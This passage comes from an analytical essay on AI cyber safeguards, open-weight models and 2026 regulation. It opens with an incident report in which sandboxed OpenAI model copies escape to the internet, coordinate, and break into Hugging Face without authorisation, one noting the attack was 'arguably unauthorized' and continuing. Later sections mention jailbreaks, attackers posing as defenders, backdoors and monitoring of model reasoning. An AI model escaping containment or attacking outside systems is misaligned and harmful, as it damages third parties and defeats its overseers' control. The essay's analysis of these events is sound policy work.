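The intrusion began during a test at OpenAI, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI wanted to measure their maximum capability, so it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers that stop its customers from using models for hacking.

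An unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. Many copies of it got stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. One copy noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. No human directed it, and it didn't raise the models' scores, since most of the copies already had the answer that OpenAI's grading program checked for.

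They got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it closed the flaws, removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. It also had to work out what the attacker had reached, using a log of more than 17,000 events. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the incident for security chiefs, wrote in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the log was full of the agents' rambling notes and test code that looked like real malware.

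The team first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 privately, without such a filter. With its help, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and access keys that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent none of the attacker's data outside the company.

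OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It also confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and using open models to investigate it when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, though OpenAI says its agents obtained some private data. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from something worse. The review he worked on, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, but it may not have been the first. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the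 security company Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month.

### What the refusals do and don't prove

Safeguards hindered a legitimate defender who needed help during a real attack, which is direct evidence for one part of Howard's argument. Hugging Face has not said which models refused or how much time it lost, so the size of the harm is unclear.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. At the time, it did not know what had attacked it, but suspected either a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

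The attack in fact came from one of OpenAI's own closed models, running on OpenAI's computers. The intrusion shows that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to prevent it from causing harm. It doesn't show that criminals can get past hosted safeguards, because the safeguards were off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed warnings. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed.

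The case also offers some evidence for safeguards. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. OpenAI sells those products, so it has a reason to rate their guardrails highly, and nobody can rerun the incident to check. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and these agents wrote openly about attacking Hugging Face.

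### Delangue, Sacks and their interests

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's report, writing on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). He told Forlini that a company in the middle of an attack can't have its tools refuse to look at malicious code or have its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", he said.

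Delangue's business depends on people using open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. His practical point is still good, but it doesn't justify his demand for models without any restrictions, because his staff needed a model that would read a log, not one that would write ransomware.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and a long-standing opponent of heavy AI regulation. He argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". As a second example, he said the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also claimed that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns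 US could lose AI race to China*, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted.

His argument works for tasks that an open model does equally well, because a refusal sends honest users to a competitor and barely inconveniences dishonest ones. Log analysis was such a task, but building browser exploits was not, at least in July, when GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview in the American government's tests. A rule against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models can handle would also require removing more limits with every Chinese release, however dangerous the tasks.

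Others took a middle position. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told AsiaOne that rules restricting legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, agreed that American guardrails were helping Chinese competitors, but thought developers should give different users different levels of access instead of removing the guardrails.

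The incident is also an argument against banning Chinese open models, as some American officials were reportedly considering that month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that such models could contain hidden backdoors, but notes that a ban would have denied Hugging Face the tool it used.

### Open models and open-source software

Delangue also said that AI safety "will be solved in the open". In July many technology companies signed a letter making a similar case. According to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who disagreed with it, the letter claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

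People who hold this view usually point to open-source software. Anyone can read its code, so many people can look for mistakes. It doesn't have to rely on secrecy, because a well-designed system stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works. Users can run it privately, and they aren't stuck if one supplier fails. The last two advantages carry over well to open-weight models. Hugging Face kept stolen credentials in-house, and it could switch models when its usual suppliers blocked it. However, Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which most small firms don't have.

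The argument about many examiners applies less well to model weights. A programmer can read a line of code, see that it is wrong and propose a correction, but nobody can do that with a file of several hundred billion numbers. Researchers who have the weights can run experiments on a model, but they can't confirm by reading it that it contains no backdoor. An examiner could easily have missed the backdoor in Qi and colleagues' model, which misbehaved only in response to a secret phrase.

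Even readable code can go unexamined for a long time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Because the code was open, the finders could check it and its maintainers could fix it, but it took a very capable examiner to notice the flaws, and in April that examiner was a closed model.

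A good cipher can be public because its users keep the key secret. An open-weight model has no equivalent of the key, because its refusals are built into the file that everyone downloads.

Open-source software and openly released models differ even more in whether people will install repairs. An open-source project can't force people to install an update, but most users want it because the flaw puts them at risk. The people most likely to misuse a dangerous model have a strong reason to keep the unrepaired version.

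People also mean different things by security. When programmers say that openness makes Linux secure, they mean that it makes Linux harder to break into. The main worry about open models is that people will use them to break into other systems, and a model could benefit from extensive scrutiny and still be good at that.

### Attack and defence in hacking and biology

So the case for openness depends on whether wide access to a capable model helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The answer could differ by field.

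In cybersecurity, defenders have some advantages. They can fix a flaw for good and send the repair to millions of machines in a day. They can also search their own code before they release it, which an outside attacker can't do. Anthropic reported in May that the serious flaws Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Saxe argued in June that defenders had been fixing such flaws far faster than attackers exploited new ones. The figures so far support his claim. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic by November and found evidence of attacks using only two of them. But attacks can go unnoticed, and people who are slow to update remain exposed after a fix exists.

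Saxe also thinks hosted models have deterred many attackers, because using one leaves a record of their methods and targets with the provider. Attackers who run GLM-5.2 themselves avoid that risk. He therefore found it strange that anyone could download GLM-5.2 while defenders couldn't get Mythos, a closed model whose developer watches for misuse around the clock. He wants defenders to have the best closed models even if some attackers get access too.

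Amodei's reply to the open letter concerned biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily bought materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it to most of the population, which takes far longer than sending out a software update.

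Amodei gains commercially if people accept this, though he offered it as a worry that testing should settle and didn't claim it was proven. The difference in speed doesn't depend on his motives. We can learn very little about whether open models would help in an epidemic from evidence that they helped defend a computer network. Screening DNA orders would narrow the gap, but only if suppliers everywhere did it.

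### How often safeguards block legitimate work

There seems to be no published figure for how often hacking safeguards stop honest users. Anthropic has at least described what it is trying to block. Anthropic divides hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
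| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), building exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Analysing logs, responding to an attack, studying malware | Allow |

Under this scheme, Fable 5 should have helped with a job like Hugging Face's. But Anthropic sets the filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A log full of attack commands probably looks a lot like an attack to the filters. Even milder material can trigger them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, complains that Fable 5 would not proofread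 that article and passed him to a weaker model. He thinks the restrictions may be making people less safe.

A low error rate can still be a serious problem for large jobs. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, independently of one another, and that a job needs n requests. The chance that the whole job goes through without a block is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If Hugging Face had sent its 17,000 events in batches of 100, it would have needed 170 requests. If f were 1%, an invented figure, the chance that none of them would be blocked would have been about 18%. Safeguards would wrongly block requests containing real attack logs much more often. A developer that reports only the share of blocked requests could therefore make its safeguards look less disruptive than they are to people who use AI agents for long investigations.

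More effort alone won't make filters precise, because attackers know what defenders' requests look like. AsiaOne reports that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models into helping by pretending to do defensive work. A filter that accepts every request from people who say they are investigating an attack will let some attackers through. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it had not yet managed to build safeguards that were both strong and precise enough for Mythos.

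### Trusted access as a remedy

Trusted access is meant to solve this by checking who the user is. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the attack, so the access can help with future attacks but came too late for this one.

Anthropic relaunched its equivalent on 6 October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* page describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware. It is open to security teams, open-source maintainers and independent researchers with a paid account. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet basic security requirements. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and building exploits, and is only for organisations with evidence of their expertise, such as professional certificates. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and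 Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

Volunteers who maintain small programs can apply for the lowest tier, though they wouldn't have qualified for the original Glasswing partnership. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, but Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand.

Two days is a long time to wait for approval during an attack. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, and the agents did much of their damage on the first. Lee advises that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". A company could avoid the delay by getting approval in advance, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake. Most approved users also have to let Anthropic retain their data, which is awkward for a company whose logs contain stolen passwords.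 Security firms need a separate approval before they use the programme for their clients, which takes about another week. A small business that calls in outside experts during an attack might therefore find that the experts can't use the programme on its behalf.

Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Howard warned about this kind of arrangement, in which a company decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. Wider and faster approval makes that power less harmful but does not remove it.

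### What Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving selected defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it in April with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

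Companies with their own security staff benefited a lot from the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These figures come from Anthropic's May update and its partners, all of whom benefit from reporting success, but Mozilla's fixes are in a product that others can inspect.

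The results for open-source software are much less impressive. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them by late May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

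By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws, but its public list marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Garrity called this a "staggering failure", though his employer, VulnCheck, sells data about software flaws and has some reason to belittle a rival source. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's and found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 flaws with a fix, including some whose maintainers had never replied to its report. Those 629 fixes are about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then. That share is still low, but it is far higher than the figure of about 0.6% that comes from dividing 217 by all the possible flaws. None of these counts include what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

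Checking the reports takes more time than finding the flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic started offering scans that maintainers can request and check themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

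Those reports can waste a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

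Cornelißen's organisation runs its own small search and checks each flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. He is promoting his own method, which would be hard to apply to tens of thousands of flaws, but the contrast suggests that maintainers respond better to fewer, more reliable reports.

This weakens the case for both trusted access and open release, because both help more people find flaws when the shortage is of people to check and fix them. Companies that fix their own code have less of this problem. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and ordinary public access to the model, with its safeguards, was enough for that work.

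Anthropic has widened access several times. In May it changed its policy on disclosing Glasswing's findings (Quartz, 2026), after lawmakers and others argued that limits on sharing them could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. In August it added Claude Mythos 5 to that code-scanning tool and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund may matter more than the model if it pays people to fix vulnerabilities.

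### The net-effect test on this case

The filters that blocked Hugging Face prevented none of the harm in this attack, because OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the models that carried it out. The filters that blocked Hugging Face did take away some protection, so judged on this incident alone, they failed the net-effect test.

The refusals probably did little harm to Hugging Face's defense, because the company had the skill and hardware to switch to an open model, GLM-5.2. A hospital with no other model might have lost nearly all the protection that AI analysis provides. The availability of an open model therefore made the safeguard less harmful to defenders, but it would also make the safeguard less useful, because attackers can switch too.

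A fair test would have to cover every attack, not only this one, and the result probably depends on the task. Reading the log of a past attack helps defenders a great deal but is of little use to most criminals, so a filter that blocks it has little harm to prevent and probably fails the test. Building a new exploit is more useful to an attacker, so a filter on that has a better chance of passing, as long as the model is much more capable than any that people can download. Anthropic's four groups roughly follow this reasoning. Fable 5's rule on finding flaws is meant to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, so Anthropic should allow more as open models improve.

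Monitoring a model and alerting people may work better than having the model refuse requests. The kind of monitoring OpenAI uses on its public products might have stopped its agents in the first few hours without preventing anyone from reading a log. But it can't protect against a downloaded copy of a model, and in July OpenAI was not using it on its most capable model.

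## Laws and restrictions: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the American measures of 2026

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which safeguards to put on their models, but governments can also require them. California's legislature tried to require safeguards for the most expensive models in 2024, and the European Union now requires them for a larger group. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two closed models, and in July American officials discussed banning Chinese open models.

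### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047, in February 2024. Like the 2023 licensing proposal, it would have regulated how companies develop models, but it did not require a licence. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or similarly grave harm.

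The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the bill would have required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

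The duty of care extended to "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. A company had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards, so showing that its model refused harmful requests on the day of release wasn't enough. The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill partly accounted for marginal risk.

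### Whether an open developer could have complied

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a submission to the bill's authors, Howard argued again that nobody can rule out harmful uses of a general-purpose tool. If creators were liable, he said, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make such tools. EleutherAI (which later helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* experiments), Hugging Face and Mozilla made a similar point in a joint letter that Mozilla (2024) published. They compared a model to a word processor that someone uses to write a ransom note, and said that some of the outcomes in the bill would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify".

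Other critics focused on the shutdown duty. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Wiener accepted some of this. In the final version, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. The bill now required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", a phrase that Mozilla and its co-signatories had called open-ended. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener also said that developers would not be responsible once someone had effectively turned an open model into a different one. Under the bill, a model counted as a different one if its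 fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

The bill's final text is muddled about cheaper fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this would exclude copies made by nearly everyone who strips a model's refusals, since they spend a tiny fraction of that sum. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the rest of the bill plainly calls for developers to consider such people.

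The amendments weakened the objection that nobody can guarantee a model's safety, because the amended bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. An open developer could have relied on worst-case testing, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and published the weights if the result fell well short of critical harm. But if the model, after being retrained for harm, could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would probably have had no lawful way to release it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* predicted this in July 2024 and found that some of the bill's supporters considered it the bill's purpose.

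Hacking was a harder case. Understanding AI compared models to trucks, which nobody would ban just because people occasionally turn them into bombs. If criminals used a Llama model in a $500 million cyberattack, but the same model had helped defenders prevent several others, it was unclear whether Meta could use those benefits in court to show that the risk had been reasonable. The net-effect test would count them, but a cautious company lawyer would have assumed that a judge might not.

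This uncertainty was a better objection than the one about small developers. A company that can spend $100 million on training a model can also afford lawyers. Small companies would have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped giving them its largest models.

### The veto and SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message doesn't mention open models.

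His point about size has held up well. Training gpt-oss-120b cost about $4 million, far below the bill's $100 million minimum, yet OpenAI considered the model capable enough to need worst-case testing. Understanding AI had warned that the minimum might make the bill ineffective as training became more efficient. A law could instead depend on what a model can do, but then somebody would have to test the model to learn whether the law applies. A computing threshold is crude, but a developer can tell in advance whether a model will exceed it.

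Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) predicted that the bill would make AI "less safe — not more" by concentrating the industry further, which was a reasonable worry. Supporters claimed that the bill would prevent disasters. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody knows whether either prediction was right.

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53. The California State Senate said the bill wrote into law the voluntary testing and safety commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require a shutdown capability or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

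An open developer can comply with SB 53, although it will rarely hear about incidents involving copies on other people's machines. American companies, including Amazon and Thinking Machines, have continued to publish weights since the law took effect. SB 53 therefore doesn't seem to have driven companies away from open release, but it requires so little of open developers that this is weak evidence about how they would have responded to SB 1047.

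### The Commerce Department's advice to wait and watch

On 30 July 2024, while Californians were debating SB 1047, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open models for the time being (NTIA, 2024). The advice imposed no requirements on developers.

NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open models, but it also lacked the evidence to rule out restrictions on future ones. It argued that immediate restrictions would prevent researchers and regulators from learning about open models. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government choose measurable warning signs for each risk, set thresholds for them, and decide in advance what it might do when a model crossed one. The agency also wanted some models tested before their developers published the weights, with the results made public where possible.

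Waiting for evidence is a problem when a release cannot be undone. The NTIA recognised this and wrote that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model. It proposed watching closed models, which usually acquire an ability first, and measuring the "policymaking runway", the time that open models take to catch up. AISI's preparation time is much the same idea. The plan is sensible, but it needs a government that can notice a problem and respond within the runway, which is now about half a year. The NTIA admitted that the American government did not yet have that capacity.

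Opponents of SB 1047 soon used the NTIA's advice against the bill. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, they cited the recommendation to monitor open models and warned that companies might leave California or withhold models from the state. Supporters could reply that the NTIA had kept restriction as an option.

The government has since done a fair amount of the monitoring, including CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which provide the kind of evidence the NTIA wanted. There is less sign of the thresholds. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of some advanced closed models, but as Gomes notes, the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

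### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones, unless the model is among the most capable. Normally, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from the documentation duty but not the other two. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations.

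The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Publishing a model lets anyone examine it, which can reasonably excuse the developer from some paperwork, but it doesn't make the model less able to help someone build a weapon, and it makes later corrections harder. Developers of these models must therefore test them against hostile use, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

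The European threshold is a tenth of California's. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold but below California's. The larger gpt-oss model is probably below both. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would come to about 3 × 10^24 operations if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 a second, a plausible rate for chips of that generation. Without the Commission's power to add models, the European law might not cover such a model at all.

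An open developer can do the testing, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, allows for this. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, reportedly committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it.

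It is less clear how much risk reduction is enough when a user can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars. If regulators judge a model in the form it was released, refusal training may satisfy them but do little to reduce risk. If they judge it with the refusals removed, some of the strongest open models could fail, and their developers would have to filter the training data or keep the weights private. The second approach is much closer to how people misuse open models.

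The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can examine models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A fine is a serious threat to Mistral or Meta but less of one to a Chinese start-up with few European customers. An order to withdraw an open model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

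Four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the law has made anyone safer. The Commission's first major cases may not involve open models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems.

There is a little evidence that regulation can keep models out of Europe. The letter from the House Science Committee Democrats cites Meta's 2024 decision not to release advanced models there that handle both images and text. Meta made that decision a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so the decision reflects uncertainty about European rules more than the duties themselves.

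### The June 2026 export-control order

The most dramatic American restriction applied only to closed models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, unless it had an export licence. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

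The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the order gave no details of the security concern. The fullest public account therefore comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted.

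Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could check these claims.

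If the claims are right, the order did badly on the net-effect test, because attackers could get whatever they lost from another model, while defenders lost Mythos 5. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, after two weeks, but others waited longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but its new filter flagged more harmless programming requests. The order would look better if officials knew of a more serious danger that they have not disclosed.

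Some of the consequences may be useful. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks, partly by how much they add to what existing tools can do. The Amazon finding would have scored low on that criterion.

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. The NTIA's proposal to set thresholds in advance would have come closer. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating only a voluntary review of new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

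### What GLM-5.2 says about acting alone

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the American order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, date the release to 13 June, the day after the order. DeepLearning.AI dated it to 16 June and wrongly placed the order only one day earlier. Z.ai advertised the model as one that customers could run anywhere without a foreign government's permission.

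Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order and as a sign that denying people American models backfires. The order may well have influenced the release's timing and advertising. But training a model of that size takes more than four days, so GLM-5.2 would have existed without the order.

GLM-5.2 also could not replace Mythos 5's most dangerous capabilities. In CAISI's tests, it was far behind even the earlier Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. It was a reasonable substitute for much of the ordinary work people did with Fable 5, so it was more a commercial threat to Anthropic than a sign that the government's security policy had failed.

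The order is a poor test of whether restriction can work, because the American government left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on sale, and both could do what had caused the alarm. Foreigners could still have used them even if China had blocked GLM-5.2, so international agreement would not have solved the problem. Anthropic was already keeping the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5 from the public, so the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 added little protection.

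GLM-5.3 is better evidence of the limits of one country acting alone. Only American companies had Mythos-level hacking ability for almost five months, until GLM-5.3 matched it. The NTIA had warned that restrictions on weights depend heavily on international agreement. One country can delay the spread of an ability that only its own companies have, but it cannot prevent the spread once a company elsewhere is willing to publish a model with that ability.

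Graylin and Rosenwasser have a stronger argument about trust. The order showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight. Britain's government began studying what such a loss would cost its economy, partly because of the order, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures for switching are less persuasive. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, the share held by Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to change models.

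### The proposed ban on Chinese open models

A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. American officials were also angry about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to PPC Land, the options included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that American companies would need a licence to deal with them.

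Another option was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly give such a guarantee for any general-purpose model, Chinese or American, so the condition would probably have amounted to a ban. Officials who worried about innovation had stopped all the earlier plans. By July, one source was describing the approach as slower and more durable than an outright ban, relying on government purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure.

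A ban would do very little to stop criminals, who can download a Chinese model whatever American law says. It would mostly affect companies that obey the law, such as Hugging Face. It might reduce the risk of hidden backdoors in American systems, and it would punish companies that had copied American models. These two arguments for a ban concern espionage and trade, and they also apply to closed Chinese models.

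A different drawback of closing American open models is that more users would choose Chinese ones. Just Security argued that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model and will build on whichever open ones they can get.

In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. But Hugging Face, an American site, was still hosting versions of GLM-5.3 in November, so any government pressure had not cut Americans off from Chinese open models.

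### The industry letter

On 24 July, technology companies responded to the talk of a ban with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Reported numbers of signatories differ because companies kept adding their names. There were 25 at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 on 2 August.

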